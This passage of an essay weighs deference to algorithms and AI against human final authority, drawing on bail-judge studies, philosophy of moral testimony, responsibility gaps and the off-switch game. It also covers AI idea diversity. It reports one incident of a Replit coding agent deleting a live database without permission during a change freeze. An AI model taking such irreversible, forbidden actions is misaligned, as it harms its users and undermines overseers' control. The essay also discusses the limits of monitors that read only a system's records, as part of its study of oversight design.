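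A judge may overrule the advice because she wants to release more people in general, which is a difference of policy and not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = misconduct rate of the people the judge released − misconduct rate of the people the algorithm would have released

They estimated the second rate from the differences among judges. For all defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share that judge released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Some judges were already close to that point, so they did not have to extend it far. This step matters a great deal because if they had instead assumed only the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have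 been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

They used it to estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the usual rate. About 69% of judges (with a standard error of 14 points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The researchers also estimated that releasing everybody would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% under the judges' actual selection.

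The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant. A judge with an hour for each case might do better, but a city choosing between its existing judges and its existing algorithm has to compare them as they are.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known exception to the rule of following the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg and is in a cast that won't fit in a cinema seat. Anyone would drop the formula's prediction, even though broken legs are so rare that no data set of cinema trips would include them.

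Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to override a statistical prediction in exceptional cases do so too often. A bail judge can find many reasons to make an exception, since the report the judge sees lists facts that the algorithm doesn't use, including homelessness, mental illness and details of the alleged crime.

In the bail data, about 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To find out how, Angelova and colleagues used the method Dawes had described and built formulas to predict the judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The better judges were more accurate than the formulas that copied them, which suggests that they knew something useful beyond those facts. The worse judges were less accurate than their formulas, which suggests that the other information they used misled them. In the terms of the lens model,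 C was probably positive for the better judges and negative for the worse ones.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so deferring more often doesn't explain the better judges' accuracy. The worse judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct very well. After they heard a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money than the worse judges, who put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

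Forbidding overrides would remove more bad exceptions than good ones, but it would also stop the judges who improve on the machine from making exceptions. If the more accurate judge should decide, only judges with a proven record should be allowed to make them. Past performance helps identify these judges. A judge's record in the first half of the cases had a correlation of 0.64 with the record in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise. Yet the researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to measure each one's performance reliably. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted which judges were better. The only background that mattered was police work, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

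Better software may also pick up unusual facts, like the broken leg, that simpler algorithms miss. The city's algorithm added up points for items such as age and past convictions. A language model could read the whole report, including the note about mental illness, though it would still miss anything that nobody wrote down.

### When to give way

Philosophers have asked a similar question about human experts. If your doctor is more reliable than you are, should you add her opinion to your own reasons, or drop your reasons and adopt her opinion? Linda Zagzebski and others defend the second answer, called preemptionism. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers preemptionism for AI systems that are demonstrably better than their users in some field.

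The argument for letting the more accurate judge decide is based on track records. In the ventilator example, the doctor who sometimes deferred finished with 79 correct answers, but would have had 82 by always deferring. Overruling a more accurate judge lowers your accuracy unless you can tell when you are likely to be right.

Lange still rejects preemptionism for AI. A system with an excellent record can miss something the user knows, and its record may persuade the user that it has already considered everything. Human experts can reveal problems by hesitating, contradicting themselves or giving reasons that others can check, and many AI systems offer fewer of these signs. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict may also be unable to explain why anyone should believe it.

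He proposes that users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of these conditions:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition is Meehl's broken-leg exception, which is hard to apply. Every report the bail judges read contained facts the algorithm ignored, so a judge could nearly always claim to meet the condition. The judges who did worse than chance could have believed they were following Lange's rule. To be useful, the condition would need to require that the extra fact predicts the outcome and that the particular judge has a record of using such facts well.

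Lange's rule is also in some tension with the theory behind it. He says an AI's answer should be one of the user's reasons and should not replace the others. But when none of the four conditions applies, under his rule the user should defer, which in practice is what preemptionism recommends. The two differ in how hard the user has to look for exceptions. Lange thinks this search would maintain experts' skills, and he accepts that few current systems would qualify for default deference.

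Aziz Huq applies the argument to law in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines four grounds for a general right to have a human decide one's case: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harm to others. He finds that none of them justifies such a right. He argues that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, would protect people better. On this view, a defendant's complaint should be that the decision procedure is bad, and replacing the machine with a person doesn't fix that if the person makes worse decisions.

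In practice, judges' deference doesn't depend only on how reliable a machine is. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed advice is easier to excuse when a release goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The algorithm was no more reliable in that period, and the judges' behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants changed little.

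### Accurate about what?

A judge, human or AI, can be more accurate about the measured outcome without being better at the job. For instance, many tools predict arrests, but an arrest depends on what the police did as well as what the defendant did. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions instead, so that people the police wrongly arrested don't count as reoffenders. But convictions leave out crimes that nobody detected or could prove.

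For bail, researchers can partly address this problem by counting only missed hearings, which courts record without relying on police suspicion. Angelova and colleagues did this and got similar results. They also tried new arrests alone, violent offences alone, and a measure that weighted each offence by its cost to society. On that last measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so judges were not generally giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

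Accuracy doesn't settle how cautious to be. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between doctors and formulas probably arise because they require different amounts of evidence before diagnosing a disease. Which is preferable then depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as in the hospital's decision about whether to hold a bed. The bail comparison avoids this problem by holding each judge's release rate fixed, so it tests only who is better at ranking defendants by risk. If an algorithm ranks them better, that is a reason to let it do the ranking, but someone still has to decide how many people to jail, which is a separate question about liberty and safety.

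### From facts to ethics

Some philosophers would give machines a part in ethical decisions too. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose an AI adviser. They start from the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge from moral philosophy who knows all the relevant facts, has no personal stake, and is calm and consistent. No person is like that, but software might come closer. The user would tell the adviser which moral principles matter to them. The adviser would gather the facts, apply the principles and recommend an action, and the user would decide whether to take it.

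A member of the intensive-care committee might say that saving lives matters most but that no patient should wait longer because of a disability. The AI adviser would check all twelve draft rules against both principles and might point out that the member's favourite rule breaks the second. This gives the adviser less authority than a bail algorithm that overrules judges. The approach modestly extends Dawes's finding that a copy of an expert's own policy can be more reliable than the expert.

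Dawes described a case of a formula helping with a dispute about values. Denver's police wanted a new bullet with more stopping power, and critics feared it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and a colleague had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping power and likely injury, then combined the two ratings with equal weights. The bullet that scored best had more stopping power than the old one and was expected to injure less, and the city adopted it. But the formula could not show that the two concerns deserved equal weight, and people had to accept that before the result could persuade them.

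Dawes was willing to use formulas even where no one could measure success. For example, a university might want students who will flourish over a whole career. Although it can't measure that when they apply, it could still add up the signs that it believes predict it. This is reasonable, but the evidence that formulas beat experts comes from cases with a measurable outcome, and we would be assuming that it also applies to cases without one.

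The assumption that the AI is more accurate is harder to justify in ethics, because matching people's verdicts shows only that it agrees with them. Defenders of an AI adviser can answer that the only standard it has to meet is the user's own principles. It can apply those with fewer mistakes than the user, who gets tired and favours friends, but it can also apply a bad principle with perfect consistency.

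In the lens model, researchers can measure how consistent the committee member is from the member's own judgements alone, but they can't calculate E, G or C without an outcome. Suppose the member has always ranked drafts by lives saved but refuses to do so for a rule that disadvantages dialysis patients. The refusal might be noise that a formula would usefully remove, or it might be a moral broken leg, a consideration that the member's stated principles had left out. With bail, court records eventually help to tell the two apart, but the committee can only argue further about whether the dialysis patients should count as an exception.

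## The case for a human last word whatever the accuracy

Even if years of records showed that the hospital's AI system made fewer mistakes than its doctors, many people would still want a doctor or a committee to have the final say. They can accept those records and argue that somebody must answer for each decision, that patients should be able to understand and challenge it, or that people should grasp the moral reasons they act on. They can also argue that a machine has no right to choose between rival values, or that a system with a good record can have a hidden fault. Some of these arguments require a person to approve individual cases, while others require only that people set the criteria.

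### What the last word can cost

This invented example involves 10,000 decisions whose right answers eventually become known. The AI alone gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. When doctors can override it, the error rate rises to 8%, or 800 errors, so giving humans the last word adds 300 errors.

The total depends on two kinds of override:

errors with override = errors of the AI alone − errors corrected + right answers spoiled

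The doctors might correct 200 of the AI's 500 errors and spoil 500 of its 9,500 right answers, which would leave 800 errors (500 − 200 + 500). They would be right in 200 of their 700 overrides. The 200 patients they helped may well hear about it, but the other 500 will probably never learn that the software had their case right.

If overrides reduce errors, as they do in some tasks, giving humans the last word doesn't sacrifice accuracy. If they add errors, a supporter of the human last word has to show either that it is worth 300 errors or that the same benefit can be had with fewer. The kind of error matters too, because 300 wrongly allocated hospital beds could kill people, while 300 bad film recommendations are a nuisance. In the hospital case, the errors also harm the patients rather than the doctors who hold the authority.

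### Somebody to answer for it

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias says that to hold a person responsible is to expect her to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or to think it right to resent, blame, praise or thank her. Either is fair only if she had control, meaning she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had other options.

Responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on who had control of it. The operator is responsible for the result if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This rule fails for machines that learn while in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and his company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the system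 had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better programming could not have prevented all such mistakes either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, Matthias rejects what he calls the "trivial solution" of having a person check each output and take responsibility for it. The software is meant for places with no pathologist, and a hospital that could supply an expert for every machine would not need the machine. He adds that nobody can supervise a machine that has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow. His argument therefore gives less support to a human last word than it first seems to, because it implies that a person's sign-off can't close the responsibility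 gap where the machine is most useful. Matthias asks instead for changes in moral practice and law.

Organisations often have a person sign off on an automated system's decisions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that person can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

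One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot gave control to the crew when they were least prepared to use it. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the warning started again. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' failure. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

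Elish doesn't claim that the pilots did nothing wrong, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so it can't show how often people blame the wrong person. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer, and injured patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned.

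A signature always provides somebody to blame, but the responsibility argument holds only if it is fair to blame that person. An organisation can take on responsibility without a person approving each output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline didn't allow this, and it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected that argument, so the airline was answerable for what the chatbot said without an employee having to sign it.

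Even if a company pays for the harm, there may be nobody who deserves moral blame. But people already accept some harms of this kind. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because the radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. It is hard to justify letting 300 more patients suffer errors so that someone can be blamed for each one. The responsibility argument supports naming a person or institution to answer for the system, but it supports requiring a signature on each case only when the signer has the time, evidence and power to disagree.

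### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" is meant to describe control good enough to justify holding a person responsible. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no agreed definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential definition in 2018. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an act when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

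Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

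A crash that Elish describes illustrates both conditions. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, and Uber's self-driving mode had switched off the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking. The people who built and ran the car surely wanted it to stop for anyone crossing the road, but it didn't respond to that reason, so tracking failed.

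The tracing condition is harder to judge. The safety driver was supposed to take over in an emergency, and the local police chief soon afterwards declined to rule out charges against her. But she meets the condition only if she understood that the software might not recognise a pedestrian and that the car would not brake by itself. If she didn't, we have to look for an engineer or manager who did and who knew they would be answerable. If no such person existed, then even with a safety driver behind the wheel, Uber had put a car on the road without meaningful human control.

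An airbag is the opposite case. It fires in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval, but it does so for the reason its designers fitted it, and they can understand and answer for what it does. It can therefore meet both the tracking and tracing conditions without a human decision at the time. Having a person approve every case isn't necessary to meet these conditions, and may not be enough to meet either.

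Liu and Xu read the principle more strictly, as requiring that people have the final say over lethal choices. They would also set the level of human authority by risk, letting AI handle data entry alone and moderate online content under supervision, but only assist with surgery or weapons. That is a sensible way to ration human attention, though it is based on how much harm a mistake would do. Tracking and tracing apply at every level of risk.

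### Decisions people can understand and contest

A patient might accept that the software is usually right and that the hospital answers for it, but still object that she doesn't know why it turned her down. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* develops this objection for public decisions. An "algocracy" is a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. Danaher is concerned with its legitimacy, meaning a public body's right to use its power over people.

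Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's objection to "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund argued that even if experts would govern better, people need reasons for a decision that they can understand and could accept. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. If software selects people for tax audits, for example, he thinks it isn't enough to tell them that it finds likely evaders; they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every line of its code.

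This problem could justify a human last word whatever the error rate, but Danaher doubts that human review would solve it. The reviewer may not understand the algorithm any better than the taxpayer does. If only specialists can understand it, everyone else has to trust them, which is a form of epistocracy. Human decisions can be obscure too. A defendant jailed after a five-minute bail hearing may learn little about the judge's reasons. Danaher also accepts that better outcomes count towards legitimacy, so he weighs the loss of understanding against them.

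Later work questions how strong the objection is. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions mostly appeal to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophers' work on it. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that obscurity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. He adds that the standards for human rulers may not apply as strongly to algorithms. If the harm comes from violated rights, a state could try to protect those rights directly, for instance by guaranteeing people reasons for decisions and a chance to appeal.

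The kind of reasons people get matters. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, criticises the popular idea of telling people what would have changed the decision. An immigration system might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit with more money in the bank. That helps her get the permit, but she has to take the advice on trust, and the state gains influence over how she lives. Parents whose child the state has removed would have little choice but to follow an algorithm's suggestion to move house or seek treatment. Pamuk argues that publishing the technical details mainly gives power to AI experts.

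She proposes publicly justifying the whole system by explaining, under standards set through politics, why it distributes benefits and burdens as it does. One of her examples is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the American State Department announced in March 2025. It used AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and the students did not see the evidence against them. Even if an official had personally approved each revocation, the public would still not have known what counted as support or why the policy was justified.

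The legitimacy argument therefore best supports public criteria and appeals to a person who can change the result. Appeals would add fewer errors than having a person approve every decision. If 400 of the 10,000 patients appealed and reviewers again raised the error rate by three percentage points, the appeals would add 12 errors. The real number might be lower, because people who received a wrong decision have more reason to appeal.

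### Taking a machine's word on a moral question

Some philosophers think the problem lies with the person who defers. Relying on "moral testimony" means believing a moral claim because someone else says it is true. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend instead of thinking them through. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

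Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why it is wrong. Someone with that understanding can explain the reasons in her own words and work out what they imply when the details change. Hills thinks this matters for justifying ourselves to others and for doing the right thing for the right reasons, and concludes that we should usually work out moral questions ourselves even when a more reliable adviser is available. A committee member who adopts a rule for allocating beds because an AI system called it fair is in Eleanor's position. She can't explain to a family why the rule is fair, and she may not notice when a new kind of patient makes it unfair.

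Other philosophers see nothing especially wrong with moral testimony. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that people often ask friends for moral advice and that taking it can be a sensible response to their own limits. David Enoch goes further in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), arguing that you should defer if doing so makes you less likely to wrong somebody, because the risk to that person matters more than your own moral achievement. In the earlier example, if the 10,000 decisions were moral ones and the AI really was more reliable, a doctor who insisted on using her own understanding would wrong 300 more patients than if she had deferred.

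A defender of Hills can answer that understanding also protects future patients, since people who always defer may lose the ability to spot a bad adviser. This is plausible, but people can keep that ability without deciding every case. The committee member could ask the system for its reasons, look for objections and adopt the rule because she finds the reasons convincing, in which case she would no longer be relying on testimony.

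Enoch's argument applies to a machine adviser only if we have grounds to think the machine is more reliable than we are about morality, and those grounds are hard to obtain without an agreed set of correct answers to test it against. That is a better reason for caution about deferring to it than the value of understanding alone. Concerns about moral testimony do not apply to factual questions, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. They support human thought about the ethical criteria and about cases that raise a new ethical question, but they do not justify overruling a forecast.

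### Who may choose the criteria

If one committee member wants to save the most lives and another wants every patient to have an equal chance, better forecasts won't settle their dispute. Somebody with the right kind of authority has to choose. Knowing more doesn't by itself confer that authority, just as a professor of constitutional law gets only one vote even though she knows more about elections than most voters do.

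Li and colleagues use the word "principal" for the person or institution authorised to set a system's goal. They argue that software can help find out what the principal wants, but that changing the goal requires the principal's authority. Liu and Xu apply a similar idea to self-driving cars. People in different cultures disagree about whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians first, and Liu and Xu want society rather than programmers to settle this.

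An AI system might predict a public vote more accurately than a small committee could. The prediction would be useful evidence, but it would not be a vote, because people can change their minds when they have to decide, and they can refuse to answer the question as put. Doctors ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted because they can't ask him, whereas a hospital can ask the public.

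This is the best argument for human authority over criteria, and it holds however accurate the machine becomes. It also implies that having just any human decide isn't enough. Nobody chose the engineers who sell the software, for example, to decide how to weigh one patient's life against another's.

For individual cases, the same argument can count against a human last word. If the committee has adopted a lottery and a consultant overrides it because she prefers to save younger patients, she replaces the hospital's values with her own. Twenty consultants with that power could follow twenty different policies, and a patient's chances would depend on who was on duty. A consultant who finds a case the committee didn't foresee has good reason to pause it and ask the committee to reconsider the rule, but that doesn't give her a general right to decide by her own criteria.

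### A person who can refuse

Unlike the earlier arguments, the insurance argument rests on doubt about the machine's record. A system that made errors in 5% of past cases may do much worse when patients or equipment change, or it may have a fault that the tests never triggered. A person who can refuse its output might limit the damage.

The value of a human last word as insurance against a hidden fault in the AI depends heavily on whether reviewers notice the fault. In the example, the last word adds 300 errors per 10,000 cases when the AI works normally. Suppose a hidden fault would cause 4,000 extra errors, and reviewers would prevent 3,000 of them. The last word then reduces errors on average if the chance of such a fault is above 300/3,000, or 10%. If reviewers would prevent only 600, the chance must be above 50%.

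More limited human control may provide most of the protection. A hospital could check random samples of cases and stop the whole system when errors jump, without letting doctors override it on an ordinary day. The fault would raise the error rate from 5% to 45%, so a sample of 20 cases would contain about nine errors instead of one. This works only if the hospital learns the right answers quickly, so it would do little about a fault whose effects took years to appear.

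The "off-switch game", a mathematical model that Li and colleagues cite, helps to show when approval of a single action is worthwhile. A robot is unsure whether its action would serve a person's goal, and it can act or leave the person free to switch it off. If the person judges correctly, the robot does better to defer. We can extend the model to people who make mistakes. Let the action do one unit of good with probability g and k units of harm otherwise, and let the person misjudge it with probability e. Deferring beats acting at once when

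(1 − g) × k × (1 − e) > g × e

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the good the person wrongly blocks. If g is 0.95 and the harm and good are equally large, the person must be wrong less than 5% of the time, and so must be more accurate than the machine. But if the harm would be ten times as large as the good, a person who is wrong up to 34% of the time is still worth asking. A less accurate judge can therefore be a useful safeguard when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

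Actions that nobody can undo often fit this description. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without permission during a freeze on changes. Asking a person before each deletion would have been slow, but deletions are rare and a needless delay does little harm.

A second danger is that the machine perfectly carries out a terrible order. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that officials who raise objections and judges who block orders protect a liberal democracy because they slow the government down. Replacing them with an obedient system would remove this protection, and making the system more accurate could make the danger worse. People who only set the criteria can't provide this protection either, since they may be the ones giving the order.

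People can refuse an unlawful or cruel order, which is a strong reason to keep them involved in individual cases when the state arrests, deports or uses force. The drawback is that officials who can block a bad policy can also block a good one. They don't need to second-guess every forecast, but they do need the power to refuse such an order and enough knowledge of the case to recognise one.

### Keeping the purposes and delegating the cases

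*The Ineliminable Anchor* uses several of these ideas to divide work between people and software. An "anchor" is any point where outside information or a standard authorised by people enters an AI system. Li and colleagues hold that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise the system's purposes and standards. Software can take over routine decisions and much of the checking once people have validated how well it does both.

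Part of their case is a short proof. Suppose that two runs of a system leave identical internal records, although one kept to its goal and the other drifted from it. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. They give the example of references in a scientific paper, where a real citation and an invented one can look identical on the page and can only be told apart by searching the literature.

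The proof shows that outside information is needed, but not that it must come from a person, since software could search the literature. Li and colleagues base the human part of the conclusion on an assumption they state openly, that the systems in question serve human purposes and that the authority to set those purposes belongs to people. The assumption is reasonable, and the argument about standing supports it, but the mathematics doesn't prove it. They also leave open whether a particular principal has a legitimate claim to set the standard, so their work wouldn't help the bed committee decide whether patients should have a vote.

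Their scheme varies human involvement by task. For checking proofs, people approve the specification and the verifier beforehand, and may have almost nothing to do while the system runs. For sorting content, people audit samples. For policy goals, AI may analyse and advise, but the principal decides. In medicine, courts or safety engineering, a person signs the final decision where the rules require someone to be answerable for it.

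For long chains of actions, Li and colleagues calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each step is right with probability at least p, provided the earlier steps were right, and the chance that a whole stretch is right must be at least τ, the longest stretch between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down to a whole number

With τ at 0.5, the system can take 13 steps between checks if p is 0.95, and 68 if p is 0.99. It also needs a check before any irreversible action. As the system becomes more reliable, people can check it less often, but they keep the same authority to change its goal.

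That difference limits how much a human last word "whatever the accuracy" can cover. Disagreement about values justifies permanent human authority over the criteria, and the need for public justification means that people must also be able to see and challenge those criteria. Neither requires a person to approve every case. Responsibility and moral understanding can justify human approval of some cases, if the person has real control or faces a new moral question. The insurance argument justifies human approval of rare actions with severe and lasting effects, and the danger of bad orders justifies a right to refuse wherever the state uses force. None of these arguments supports having a person approve all 10,000 cases just so that a person is involved.

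In the hospital, perhaps 200 of the 10,000 decisions would take a bed from a patient already in it. If a consultant had to approve only those, and did as badly as in the original example, there would be six extra errors instead of 300. The committee would still have to decide whether giving the patients in those beds a human decision justifies six extra errors.

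## Does AI widen the range of options?

Whoever decides on the bed rules can choose only among rules that someone has proposed. Those who favour having AI propose and people judge assume that AI will offer more options and a better selection of them. Researchers have tested this mostly with ideas for new products, stories and unusual uses for household objects, because people can produce and rate these quickly.

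### Number, quality, novelty and diversity

One list of options can be better than another in several ways, and AI doesn't improve all of them. Suppose the intensive-care committee gets twelve draft rules from its software. *Average quality* is how good a typical draft is. *Novelty* is how much a draft differs from the rules hospitals already use, and *idea diversity* is how much the twelve drafts differ from one another. Twelve versions of one unheard-of rule would be novel but not diverse, while familiar rules from twelve different countries might be diverse.

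AI clearly increases the number of drafts available. A model can write hundreds for almost nothing, whereas *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual cost of a single idea in a company at tens to hundreds of dollars, including meetings and travel.

Researchers usually measure quality and novelty by asking people for ratings. Nobody can keep several hundred ideas in mind at once, so they use software to measure diversity. An *embedding* model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Each list works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

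similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated texts. Averaging it over every pair (66 pairs for twelve drafts) gives one figure for the whole set, and a lower figure means a more diverse set. For example, an adjustable book holder and a laptop riser are very similar by this measure, and both are much less similar to a strap that fastens a water bottle to a backpack.

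Embedding similarity is a rough measure of how alike two answers are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people judge likeness by both content and form, while embeddings of whole answers capture content only partially and form hardly at all. Different embedding models also produce different figures, so a similarity of 0.4 in one experiment may not mean the same as 0.4 in another.

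### Students against GPT-4

In 2021, before students had chatbots, fifty MBA students in a business-school class competed to invent physical products that college students might buy for $50 or less. Terwiesch and colleagues drew 200 of their ideas at random and had the March 2023 version of GPT-4 write another 200. GPT-4 received the same brief as the students for half of its ideas, and for the other half it also received six ideas that earlier classes had liked.

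College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product on a five-step scale from "definitely would not" (0%) to "definitely would" (100%). About 20 people rated each idea, and another group rated the ideas for novelty.

| | Students | GPT-4, brief only | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the best 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
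| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity within the set | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

The students and GPT-4 each contributed 200 ideas, and 35 of the 40 that people most wanted to buy came from GPT-4. The difference between GPT-4 and the students is too large to be chance, though the difference between the two sets of GPT-4 ideas could be.

To test whether GPT-4's advantage came only from writing better sales copy, Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite all the student ideas in its own style and asked new people to rate both versions. Purchase intent was about one percentage point higher for the rewritten versions, a difference that could be due to chance. The students were MBA students, who are practised at pitching, so the same rewriting might help other people more.

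GPT-4's ideas were only slightly less novel than the students', but they were much more alike. When the researchers plotted all 400 ideas on a map divided into 35 squares, student ideas fell in 20 squares and GPT-4 ideas in 16. Students also write in more varied styles, which could make their ideas look more different than they are, so the researchers had another model rewrite every idea in the same neutral product-listing style. Between 80% and 90% of the difference in similarity remained, so most of it came from the ideas themselves.

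The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people said they wanted to buy it. Students and GPT-4 also produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both purchase intent and novelty. On this evidence, a company looking for one product to sell would have lost little by using GPT-4 instead of students. But people don't always buy what they say they would, and they may rate a product lower only because it is unfamiliar.

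Outside this contest, too, AI ideas have been less diverse than people's. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed five datasets from four studies, including their own. The tasks ranged from unusual uses for an object to business ideas for reusing materials, and the models were GPT-3 and GPT-4. AI ideas were more alike in every comparison, with similarity scores 0.09 higher on average. The gap was tiny for GPT-3's unusual uses (0.19 against 0.172 for people) and much larger for the business ideas.

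### What sameness costs

A committee that can throw away the drafts it dislikes should care most about the best one. For a judge who always recognises the best option, the earlier formula for the gain from extra drafts becomes

expected best = mean + s × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

As before, ρ is the correlation in quality between options, and m(n) is the figure for n independent options, about 2.5 for a hundred. The standard deviation of quality, s, converts the result to the units of the ratings.

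The square root appears because each option's quality has two parts, one shared by the whole list and one specific to the option. If a model keeps suggesting dorm organisers, for instance, all of its ideas do badly when students don't want them. The shared part accounts for a share ρ of the variance and moves every option up or down together, so choosing among the options gains nothing from it. The specific part has a standard deviation of s × √(1 − ρ), so the best of n options is m(n) × s × √(1 − ρ) above the mean.

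Suppose s is 10 percentage points of purchase intent, a figure invented for illustration. A hundred independent ideas with the students' average of 40.4% would have an expected best of about 65.5%. A hundred ideas with GPT-4's average of 46.4% would have a higher expected best if their correlation were below about 0.42. At that correlation, writing a thousand ideas instead of a hundred would increase the gap between the expected best and the average by 29%, while making the hundred ideas independent would increase it by 31%.

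The 0.42 here is close to GPT-4's average similarity of 0.414 only by coincidence. Embedding similarity compares what texts mean, while ρ compares how good the ideas are. Two dorm organisers may have nearly identical descriptions even if one is handy and the other falls apart, and two unrelated products may fail for the same reason. To estimate ρ, somebody would have to rate lists from many contests.

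In the actual contest, the spread of quality was about the same in all three sets. That spread already equals s × √(1 − ρ), because a part common to every idea doesn't add to the differences between them. So GPT-4's higher average carried over to its best ideas, even though its ideas were more alike. But we can't tell from one contest how much of the high average came from a common theme that happened to suit the buyers. Under another brief, equally similar ideas might all be bad.

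### Ways to get more variety

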